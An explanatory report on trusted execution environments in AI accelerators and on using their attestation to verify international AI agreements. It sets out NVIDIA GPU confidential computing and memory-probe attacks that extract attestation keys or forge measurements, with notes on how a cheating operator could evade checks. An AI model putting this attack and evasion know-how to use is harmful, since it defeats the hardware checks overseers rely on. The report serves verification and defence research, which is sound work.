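# Trusted execution environments for AI accelerators: why they break, how to harden them, and how to check them with power, timing and network signals

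## What is a trusted execution environment on an AI chip, and what would a verifier ask of it?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that runs code and holds data out of reach of the machine's owner and operating system. A running TEE is also called an enclave. On a server without a TEE, whoever administers the machine can read any program's memory and alter what the program does. Encryption already protects data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and TEEs protect the data during that work. Vendors market running whole workloads inside TEEs as confidential computing. Intel, AMD and Arm have TEE designs for server processors, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run much of today's AI.

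Vendors designed TEEs for cloud customers, such as a bank that wants to rent a server without letting the cloud provider read its records. AI governance researchers are interested in them because a TEE can also produce a signed statement of the software it started with. A government or treaty body might use such statements to check that a company or a rival state is keeping to rules on AI. Aarne's conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* calls the general aim verifiability, meaning that the operator of a data centre should be able to make claims about its configuration and operation that third parties can check.

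### How the protection works

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes a three-step cycle. The processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload. It computes on the data inside the isolated area, then encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. The hardware holds the keys, which even the most privileged software on the machine cannot read.

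Intel's SGX, an early design, protects a single program, which developers have to split into a trusted and an untrusted part. Newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share one physical server with many others. The processor encrypts the memory of this confidential virtual machine to keep the host from reading it. The host is the server and its system software outside the TEE. It still creates the virtual machine and can stop it at any time. On current AI servers, the confidential virtual machine also controls the protected GPU, and a remote party checks a signed report from both the virtual machine and the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

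A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a claim of protection to hold. (Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip or board.) On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the host's operating system and its hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines. Confidential computing removes both from the TCB. ANSSI divides the rest into a manufacturer's part, which is the processor with its firmware, and a user's part, which is the code inside the enclave. In practice the division is less clear, because cloud providers often supply some of the early start-up software inside the customer's enclave, and customers cannot always inspect it.

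The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the work of an industry body, defines a TEE by the confidentiality of its data, the integrity of its data and the integrity of its code. It treats the ability to prove these things to outsiders as a feature that many TEEs also have. For checking AI rules a slightly different grouping is more useful:

- **Confidentiality:** nobody outside the enclave can read the data in it.
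- **Integrity:** nobody outside the enclave can alter its data or code.
- **Proof of what runs:** an outsider can obtain believable evidence of the hardware and software in use.

An attack can defeat one of these without affecting the others. Someone who infers a few facts about a model from a chip's power draw has breached confidentiality, but the chip's results remain correct. Proof of what runs, however, depends on one small secret, the attestation key that the chip uses to sign its reports. An owner who extracts that key can forge the proof without touching any workload.

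No TEE can guarantee availability, because the owner can always cut the power. The Consortium leaves such attacks out of scope. A cloud customer can treat an outage as a commercial matter, but a body checking compliance with an agreement would not know from the outage alone whether the chip had failed or the owner was refusing to cooperate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that a regime could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

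### How a chip proves what it started

The machine begins collecting evidence when it starts. Under measured boot, each stage of software measures the next before starting it. A measurement is typically a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the measured code changes. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give an example with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the operating system's core. The bootloader must not be able to change its own measurement, so the read-only code signs that measurement or stores it where later software cannot alter it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, called the root of trust, so outsiders have to accept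 it on the manufacturer's word. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attestation key is derived from a secret held there.

Secure boot prevents system software from starting unless it has an approved signature, whereas measured boot only records what started.

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a particular chip started with approved firmware. A simple exchange, close to the one the Consortium outlines, runs as follows.

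1. The verifier opens a secure connection to the machine and sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
2. The host passes the nonce to the chip's protected hardware.
3. That hardware gathers the start-up measurements, the chip's identity, its firmware version and its security settings, adds the nonce, and signs the whole with the attestation key. The product is the attestation report.
4. The host returns the report along with certificates, in which the vendor vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
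5. The verifier traces the certificates back to the vendor's public root key and confirms that the vendor has not revoked them.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that approved software should produce.

For measurements *m*, nonce *n* and attestation key *k*, the chip returns *m*, *n* and the signature Sign*ₖ*(*m*, *n*). The host relays these values but cannot validly sign different ones without *k*. The report can also include a key for an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. A cloud customer would normally use this connection to send the secrets that unlock the data, but only after the report passes the check.

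The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a dishonest operator could save one good report, switch to other software and present the old report indefinitely, since its signature would remain valid. A report signed before the verifier chose *n* cannot contain *n*, except by a lucky guess. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip may have collected the underlying values long before, for instance at start-up. A verifier who sees only a network connection also cannot tell where the TEE physically is, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), or whether the host is relaying the exchange to a machine somewhere else.

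### What a verification regime would ask

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that runs the accelerators, as specialised AI chips are also called, and must show that it keeps the rules. It may be a company or a government. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims. (Birkholz and colleagues use "verifier" more narrowly, for whatever person or program appraises an attestation report.)

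The arrangement needs the prover's participation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, contrast it with unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, which can show in broad terms what another state is investing in computing or power supply but give little reliable information about the computations themselves.

In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the prover confidentially declares its large clusters and what it does with them, down to model weights, data and training code. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, so small projects fall outside. The verifier then has four claims to establish:

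- The declared work took place as declared.
- The declared work satisfies the rules, for example by passing a required safety evaluation.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no undeclared large clusters.

If all four hold, no large-scale use of AI chips can have broken the rules. If the verifier checks one poorly, a rational prover will cheat there, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

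TEEs in declared chips are most directly relevant to the first and third claims, that declared workloads are what the prover says and that no large undeclared workloads run on declared chips. They can also help with safety evaluations, because an enclave can hide the prover's model from the verifier and the verifier's test questions from the prover. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Finding hidden clusters mostly requires other methods, because undeclared chips don't send the verifier any reports.

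According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), workload attestation on AI accelerators needs more research and development before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on it. The paper also describes TEEs as better suited to bounded tasks on a single GPU than to full training runs. The single-GPU limit has begun to ease. The Blackwell benchmarking paper describes encrypted links between several GPUs in one protected system, but such a system is still far smaller than a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

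### When the suspect owns the building

Cloud customers distrust the host's software and administrators but usually rely on the data centre's locks and guards. Intel and AMD exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their TEEs' threat models, so *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that customers have to trust the place where the machine stands. Researchers often exclude such attacks too. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes an attacker who controls the host but excludes one who taps the memory bus or swaps the GPU.

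This trade-off makes sense for the market, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by stealing from one customer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the commercial products as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators, and finds that the trend has been towards low overhead, even when that means weaker resistance to physical attacks.

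A verifier can't rely on the data center's guards, because the suspected party owns the building, hires the staff and has years of physical access to the chips. That party may be a state with its own laboratories and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the verifier under government coordination. The Consortium aims only to make attacks economically or logically unviable, and it acknowledges that nation states may weigh those considerations differently.

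The change of roles also changes which security property matters most. A bank that rents a server cares most about confidentiality, because the data in the enclave are its own. Under verification, most of the data belong to the prover, so hiding them from the prover's own host achieves little. The verifier needs integrity and proof of what is running. Only a few secrets, mainly the attestation key and any confidential test questions, must stay hidden from the prover, who owns the building and has a strong motive to extract them.

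ANSSI advises users who regard their provider as potentially hostile not to rely on confidential computing, and to move to a provider they trust or to dedicated hardware in a controlled place. A verifier cannot follow that advice, because it has to inspect the prover's own data centre. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which deals with certifying proprietary software, recommends that a neutral third party host the machine, so that no party with an incentive to cheat has physical access to it. This looks workable for a small auditing service, but a prover would have to give up custody of the accelerators on which it trains its models, which few companies and even fewer states would accept. Aarne suggests leaving the machines where they are and combining attestation with physical security that outsiders can check, such as tamper-evident cameras.

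### Why proof of start-up is not a record of work

Even if nobody has broken a TEE, its attestation report describes only a state, while many rules on AI concern histories and quantities, such as how much computing went into a model and what data it was trained on. If a chip starts approved software and answers the verifier's challenge correctly, the report would look the same whether the chip then sat idle for a month or trained a model without pause. The approved software may also be general-purpose, and a training program can keep the same fingerprint whatever data the prover later feeds it. ANSSI adds that an enclave can gain memory after start-up, and the report does not reflect what that memory contains. The verifier therefore depends on the measured code to check whatever it loads afterwards.

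A prover might also restart a chip with unapproved firmware, do forbidden work, and restore the approved version before the next challenge. Baker and colleagues list several possible remedies. Developers could make secure boot infeasible to switch off, or build in a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Verifiers could send challenges at random times and demand quick answers, or install outside sensors such as electricity meters.

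A verifier would also need to check that the prover has not left out any workloads. Baker and colleagues propose that the chips' system software sign a certificate for each workload, recording which code and data produced which result. A prover could hand over the certificates for its permitted jobs and delete the rest. To guard against this, the chips could keep a protected count of the certificates they have issued, or each certificate could state the computing time it covers, so that the verifier can compare the sum of these times with the total computing time available.

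Suppose a prover declares 10,000 accelerators and claims that all of them ran continuously for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 15 million, the remaining 6.6 million equal the work of about 3,000 chips over the whole period, enough to count as large-scale. This comparison works only if the certificates are genuine. A prover who has extracted the attestation keys could account for the missing hours by signing certificates for permitted jobs that never ran. An independent measurement of total chip-hours would not expose this by itself, because the forged certificates would add up to the same total. The verifier would also need evidence from outside the enclave about what the chips were running during those hours.

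## How does a current GPU keep its owner out, and what does it rely on?

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and opened it to early users in July 2023. Customers can run existing AI programs on a protected GPU without changing them. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the protection works, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the missing detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's drivers (the software through which an operating system controls a device), intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not observe the firmware inside the chip, so their account of it is partly inference.

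The design assumes an attacker who controls the host, can read and alter everything on the link between the processor and the GPU, and can replace the GPU's firmware or unplug the card. It is not meant to stop someone who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### Starting the chip in a known state

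Several hardware units inside the GPU handle security. The Foundation Security Processor checks firmware early in start-up. The GPU System Processor, or control processor, manages the GPU's resources and establishes encryption keys with the confidential virtual machine. A secure processor called SEC2 sets up the protected memory, produces the attestation report, checks signed commands and erases memory after use. Copy engines move data in and out of the GPU, encrypting or decrypting it on the way.

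NVIDIA's own accounts differ on which unit handles attestation. It is the Foundation Security Processor in a company talk and SEC2 in the patents. Gu and colleagues think the discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both units are inside the trusted boundary. An inspector reviewing the attestation code would still need to know where it runs.

Secure boot starts with the Foundation Security Processor, whose read-only code checks the processor's own firmware. Some boards have a separate controller that checks the same firmware first. The driver in the confidential virtual machine then supplies the control processor's firmware in two parts. The Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first part and starts it, and the first part verifies the second. The driver therefore cannot alter the firmware without breaking the signature. According to an NVIDIA engineer whom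 Gu and colleagues cite, the control processor then starts SEC2, although this step cannot be seen from outside the chip.

The host's administrator decides whether the GPU runs in protected mode. A change of mode takes effect only after a reset. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until firmware has erased it (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). This protects the previous user's data, but an owner could still switch protection off between two challenges.

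### Keys and barriers

Once the control processor is ready, the driver and the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a value computed from a private random number, then combines the value it receives with its own number. Both arrive at the same master secret, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute. From it they derive 44 keys:

- The control processor has 6: two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, and two for reports of memory errors.
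- SEC2 has 6: an encryption key and a signing key each for ordinary programs, for system software and for memory erasure.
- The eight copy engines have 32. Each engine has four, because it uses separate keys for the two directions of travel and for ordinary programs and system software.

Separate keys limit the damage if one of them leaks. But anyone who obtains the master secret can derive all 44.

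On an unprotected GPU, the host's administrator can read the GPU's memory and change its registers, the small storage cells that control the hardware. In protected mode, a firewall hides most registers and blocks the host from the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Data in this region are unencrypted because the GPU has to compute on them, so their secrecy depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to probe memory in the same package as the processor. Once a compute unit accesses the region, the hardware stops it from reaching any memory outside it.

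Protected mode also restricts maintenance access. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the server's remote-management controller to anonymous data about the card's health. A developer mode re-enables the counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

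To test the register firewall, Gu and colleagues read the whole address range through which the host sees the registers, about 4.2 million reads, with protection off and then on. In protected mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, 0.19% returned errors, and 1,042 fields still returned other values. The 99.78% figure somewhat overstates the firewall's effect, because about 80% of the reads had returned errors even with protection off. The number of fields with non-zero values is a fairer measure, and it fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA does not document what most of the remaining fields do, and the team called on the company to explain why they need to stay readable. The team did not try to write to the registers, so the test does not show which of them the host can still change.

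### One block of data, there and back

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and the design treats the link between them as untrusted. They exchange data through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory that the host can also see. A block of model weights would travel as follows.

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts the block with a copy-engine key and adds an authentication tag, a short code that only a holder of the key can compute.
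2. It places the encrypted block in the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the block across the link, checks the tag and decrypts the block into the GPU's protected region.
4. The compute units work on the unencrypted data.
5. A copy engine encrypts the result with the key for the return direction and writes it to the staging buffer.
6. Software in the virtual machine checks the tag and decrypts the result into private memory.

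Both ends also count the messages and feed the count into the encryption. If the host replays an old message, the receiver's count has already advanced, so the tag no longer matches.

For user data, Gu and colleagues present part of this sequence as reasoned speculation. They saw programs collect the copy-engine keys, but CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, handles the transfers in closed software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* provides more direct evidence for transfers from the GPU back to the virtual machine. While a GPU sent back 8.25 GiB of data, the virtual machine logged decryption calls totalling 8.44 GiB.

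### The certificate chain and the 64 records

NVIDIA burns a unique secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives its attestation key from this identity key and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should produce a different attestation key.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies an attestation certificate, signed with the identity key, and a device identity certificate, signed by NVIDIA. The driver supplies the other three, for the provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. A checking program in the virtual machine replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked.

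An attacker who extracted the identity key could certify their own attestation key and forge reports with it. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all its copies of these private keys during manufacture, but outsiders have to trust that it does.

The attestation report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block in the report identifies the driver and firmware versions. The checking program uses these versions to fetch signed reference values from NVIDIA, then compares the records with those values. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to ready and start sending it work.

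NVIDIA issues the reference values for its own driver and firmware, so a verifier cannot use this check to learn which model or training program the GPU is running. That evidence has to come from the virtual machine's attestation. The check also depends on NVIDIA's online services. Nertney describes local checking for sites with no outside connection, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date. In an agreement between the United States and a rival, the rival would be relying on an American company to say which chips and firmware are sound.

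### Gaps on the six data paths

Gu and colleagues identified six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU, looked for weaknesses in each, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

| Data path | What remains exposed | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to and from the control processor | Encryption covers the message contents but not the headers and queue positions. The host can follow the activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands. | Encrypt the metadata as well |
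| Memory transfers through the control processor | Large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, so the delay hints at the size. | Make the handling time constant, or add random variation |
| Reports of memory errors | A pointer shows when the GPU logs a new error. Errors are rare, so the risk is low. | None |
| Unified memory, which moves data automatically between processor and GPU memory | SEC2's command queue and completion signals are in plain view. The host might point SEC2 to a false list of commands, though signature checks should reject altered ones. | Encrypt the exposed fields |
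| Memory erasure | The host can read the signed commands and tamper with the signals that report completion. | Protect the erasure channel more strongly |
| CUDA programs, including user data and model weights | Unknown, because the software is closed. | Encrypt everything in transit, or keep it in the protected region |

None of these findings gave the team a key, the contents of an encrypted message or a way to forge an attestation report. The team tested one H100 at a time with particular driver versions, so later software may behave differently.

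A verifier needs integrity more than secrecy, so the possible interference with commands matters more to it than the exposed metadata, which is only one of several ways a host can learn about a workload. Gu and colleagues say the interference might partly undermine correct execution, but they did not demonstrate a complete attack of this kind.

The erasure channel has a similar problem. SEC2 can decrypt and verify incoming data but cannot encrypt outgoing data, so its completion signals go back unprotected. In principle, a forged signal could lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it is. NVIDIA has since given the channel its own pair of keys. One of them is still unused, and the team suspects that NVIDIA will eventually use it to hide the commands, which would still leave the completion signals exposed.

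Gu and colleagues attribute the gaps to compatibility, because NVIDIA added the protection to an existing software stack and each path needs its own update. They could establish the least about the most important path, the one for training data and model weights.

### What newer generations add

A large model does not fit on a single GPU. Hopper has a protected mode in which one virtual machine uses eight GPUs, but NVIDIA says this mode does not encrypt traffic on NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. Someone who could tap those links might read or alter the data.

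Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs. Software support came later than the hardware. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Blackwell was still limited to one GPU per virtual machine in August 2025, whereas the 2026 benchmark ran all eight together. The same release notes list neither Blackwell nor Hopper's eight-GPU mode as able to replace its encryption keys during a run yet. This is a weakness for long jobs, because a host that recorded the traffic for months would collect a great deal of material encrypted under the same keys.

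NVIDIA also plans to eliminate the staging buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a hardware-encrypted link that would let a Blackwell GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly, if the processor supports it. This should be faster and leave fewer places where software could fail to encrypt data, but the virtual machine has to include the GPU in its trusted computing base. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but the system in the June Blackwell benchmark still used staging buffers.

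For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain spanning the 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections in one rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. A rack is a far more useful unit for a verifier than a single GPU, but a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 139 racks, and the verifier would have to establish that all their domains belong to the same declared job. The evidence for Rubin's protection so far is NVIDIA's description, since Gu and colleagues tested only the H100.

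Other makers' accelerators are harder to assess. Gu and colleagues call NVIDIA's system the first commercial one for GPUs, and point to research designs for two other kinds of AI chip, intelligence processing units and neural processing units. VentureBeat contrasts Rubin with AMD's Helios rack, where it says AMD has prioritized open connection standards. That comparison does not establish how much protection Helios offers, so a regime covering several makers' chips could not assume they all match NVIDIA's.

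### What protection costs

A large loss of performance would give operators a reason to leave protection off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two authors at Confidential.ai, compares the same workloads with protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. It measures only the effect on performance and assumes that the protection is secure.

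With well-configured software, protected mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight when serving a language model of 229 billion parameters. A tuned single-GPU setup lost less than 1%. With standard serving software, however, a single GPU lost 35 to 39% because protected mode made it wait for the CPU after every step.

Much of the cost on a single GPU comes from giving it instructions. Each submission of work through the encrypted command channel takes about 12 microseconds longer than an unprotected one, so for *n* submissions the added time per step is roughly

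*n* × 12 microseconds.

In one test, the software made about 185 submissions per step, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51, so throughput fell by a third. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling many submissions into one.

Bundling cannot avoid the encryption between GPUs, which reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18% in most tests and made small messages about four times slower. Training slows down more than serving, because GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. Training steps took 10 to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers, and 24% longer for a model trained with 8-bit numbers. At 13%, a 90-day training run would take almost 102 days. The slowdown may well be larger across many servers. The study did not measure this, but notes that protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and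 the network card, so the data must go through the processor.

In other measurements, the overhead varies widely between setups. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its table for the newer B300 shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen settings reach 98%. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, measured losses of 35 to 63% with a small language model on an H200, a Hopper chip. These figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that overhead depends at least as much on the operator's software as on the chip.

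Protection can also change a chip's power draw. In one of the badly configured Blackwell runs, power fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was idle more often. A verifier who measures power would have to allow for this.

### Why the GPU is only as safe as the processor beside it

NVIDIA's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine running on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives them, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

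The driver inside the virtual machine holds the master secret from the key exchange, so an attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory can derive the 44 keys and decrypt the traffic in both directions. An attacker who can also change that memory could alter a training program before it reaches the GPU, or make the checking program accept a bad report. The GPU would carry out the altered commands because they would arrive correctly encrypted and signed.

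Such an attack can succeed without compromising the GPU's own firmware or attestation key. The GPU could keep producing genuine reports of approved firmware while the verifier's evidence about the workload was false. A broken processor enclave can also let a prover present another GPU's report as its own.

Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in these processor enclaves, eight on AMD's design and four on Intel's. Even without such flaws, Schambach and colleagues point out, administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing workloads, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and access its data. They propose releasing decryption keys only to an application that has itself passed attestation, and disabling the functions that would let an administrator copy its memory.

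NVIDIA also depends on Intel and AMD for part of its protection against physical attacks. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one of NVIDIA's stated goals is to stop interposers on the link to the GPU or on the server's main memory from leaking data or code. A memory interposer is a device placed between a processor and its memory module to observe or alter the traffic. NVIDIA's own encryption covers the link, while Intel's and AMD's encryption covers the main memory, where the virtual machine keeps its data and the master secret.

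## How did cheap memory probes defeat fully patched enclaves?

In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks on the encryption that protects a server's main memory. Each attack used a memory interposer, and NVIDIA relies on Intel's and AMD's encryption to defeat such devices. Both groups exploited gaps in what the encryption on current servers guarantees, without breaking the cipher or finding the memory encryption key.

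For such an attack, someone generally has to open the server and fit the device between a memory module and its socket, and the attacker has to control the host's software. TEEs are supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the host, so physical access is the only extra requirement. The owner of a data centre has both physical access and control of the host.

### Matching patterns without the key

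Suppose an enclave handles a secret of eight binary digits and writes them one after another to the same place in memory. With the processor's key, a 0 at that address always encrypts to K7 and a 1 always encrypts to P2. The probe records:

P2 K7 K7 P2 P2 K7 P2 K7

The observer cannot decrypt either symbol, but there are only two, so the secret must be 10011010 or its opposite, 01100101. Programs often fill memory with zeros before using it. If the observer saw K7 then, K7 stands for 0 and the secret is 10011010.

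In symbols, a processor with key *k* that writes value *v* to address *a* sends out the ciphertext

*c* = E*ₖ*(*a*, *v*).

Nothing in this formula changes between two writes of the same value to the same address, so cryptographers call the encryption deterministic. Randomised encryption adds an ingredient *r* that differs at every write:

*c* = E*ₖ*(*a*, *v*, *r*).

The eight digits would then produce eight unrelated ciphertexts, and the observer would have nothing to match.

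Intel (2026) describes this weakness in a technical paper on its memory protections. Its processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and an observer who watches one block for long enough can build a dictionary of its ciphertexts. The encryption depends on the block's address, so each location needs its own dictionary. A block can hold 2¹²⁸ values, so the method works only on data that take few values or that the observer can predict.

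Some cryptographic software produces this kind of data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that common signing code computes a small table of numbers, then reads entries from it in an order that depends on the secret key. An observer who has recorded the encrypted entries can recognise which one the code reads, and each match reveals part of the key. The team recovered an Intel signing key by observing a single signature.

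### Why servers have weaker memory encryption than older PCs

Intel's first enclaves, on PC processors, did not have this weakness. They used randomised encryption and also protected against replay, in which an attacker puts old encrypted data back into memory. As *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes, the processor kept a version record for every block of enclave memory in a tree, with the top of the tree inside the chip. If someone restored an old block, its version no longer matched the tree.

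The tree was practical because it covered very little memory. In 2019, the largest protected area on an Intel processor had 93.5 MB of usable space. Chuang and colleagues report that the limit on PC chips eventually reached 512 MB, and that Intel changed the encryption because it wanted to support 1 TB on servers. With one version record for each 64-byte block, going from 512 MB to 1 TB raises the number of records from about 8 million to about 17 billion. If each record in the tree covers eight below it, the tree also grows from 8 levels to 12, and the processor may have to check several of them each time it fetches data from memory. On a server that runs whole virtual machines, these checks would slow nearly all of the work.

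Intel therefore chose an encryption method that needs no stored versions, which made confidential virtual machines practical but gave up the randomisation and the replay protection. The older design was also vulnerable to memory probes. Lee and colleagues attached one to a PC with SGX and recorded only the addresses that the processor requested, which it sent unencrypted. They recovered most of the sensitive data in a spell-checker and a database cache from the pattern of addresses, but they did not obtain an attestation key and could not change anything in the enclave.

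### From DDR4 to DDR5

WireTap and Battering RAM, the first two attacks of 2025, worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail followed in October and worked on DDR5, the newer standard that current servers use. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended this line of research in September 2026. The table covers Intel's SGX, its newer TDX for confidential virtual machines, and SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX.

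| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | What the probe did | Properties that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Recorded encrypted traffic | Confidentiality, and through it proof of what runs |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirected memory accesses | Confidentiality, integrity and proof of what runs |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Recorded encrypted traffic | Confidentiality, and on Intel chips proof of what runs |
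| DDRop | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Discarded writes to memory | Integrity, and on TDX also confidentiality and proof of what runs |

In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a dictionary of ciphertexts, much as in the example above, on third-generation Intel Xeon servers. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use the method against SGX attestation keys.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which actively interferes with memory. Their device makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells, so an attacker can reach an enclave's data through an address that the processor does not protect. On SGX, this let the researchers read and change protected memory at will. The processor could not detect this because this kind of encryption does not check whether somebody has moved or replaced the data.

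The KU Leuven team had already used false addresses in its 2024 BadRAM attack, which needed only about $10 of equipment. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Intel's firmware, for example, checks for duplicate addresses before it enables confidential computing. Battering RAM evades such a check because its device, which cost less than 50 euros, can behave like an ordinary memory connection while the server starts and redirect memory accesses afterwards. On SEV-SNP, the attack let a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor pass attestation as genuine.

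DDR5's redesigned command format blocks the redirection trick, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). But it does not prevent an attacker from recording traffic. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues recorded DDR5 traffic on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. They could watch only a small part of the server's memory at once, so they used their control of the operating system to put the enclave's data there. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

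On the AMD server, the team faced a newer defence called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. A probe on the wires bypasses it. The researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. This key belonged to a workload, so the result breached confidentiality without giving them the means to forge AMD's attestation reports. (Another team has since extracted the secret behind those reports from an older AMD processor by software alone, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes.)

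DDRop exploits the missing replay protection. Its device drops selected writes, so the processor keeps reading an old value that still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this on TDX to read and change the memory of other virtual machines. They also replaced the start-up measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement, so the attackers didn't need the signing key. The impact on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

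TEE.fail had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, which might have revealed the probe. DDRop runs at the memory's full speed. Intel had recommended an optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode stops DDRop from tampering with other virtual machines, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

### What one stolen key can vouch for

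Intel gives each server a secret provisioning certification key and issues a certificate for it. A small enclave written by Intel uses this key to certify the server's attestation key, which signs reports for both SGX and TDX. TEE.fail extracted the provisioning certification key. An attacker with this key could certify attestation keys of their own making and sign any report they liked, on any computer, without running a TEE.

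The key came from a server with the status "UpToDate", which means that it had every security update Intel required, so a check of patch levels could not reveal the weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

A forged report would pass every step of the basic exchange between a verifier and a chip. The certificates lead back to Intel's root key, and Intel has no reason to revoke them until somebody discovers the theft. The nonce is fresh because the forger signs after receiving it. The measurements match the reference values because the forger copies them.

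The key identifies the server it came from, so an attentive verifier would notice if one server's certificate backed reports from hundreds of supposedly different machines. A prover could avoid this by extracting a separate key from each server. For 10,000 accelerators at eight to a server, that would take 1,250 extractions. This would be tedious but affordable for an organisation that can run such a cluster, especially since it can reuse the probe.

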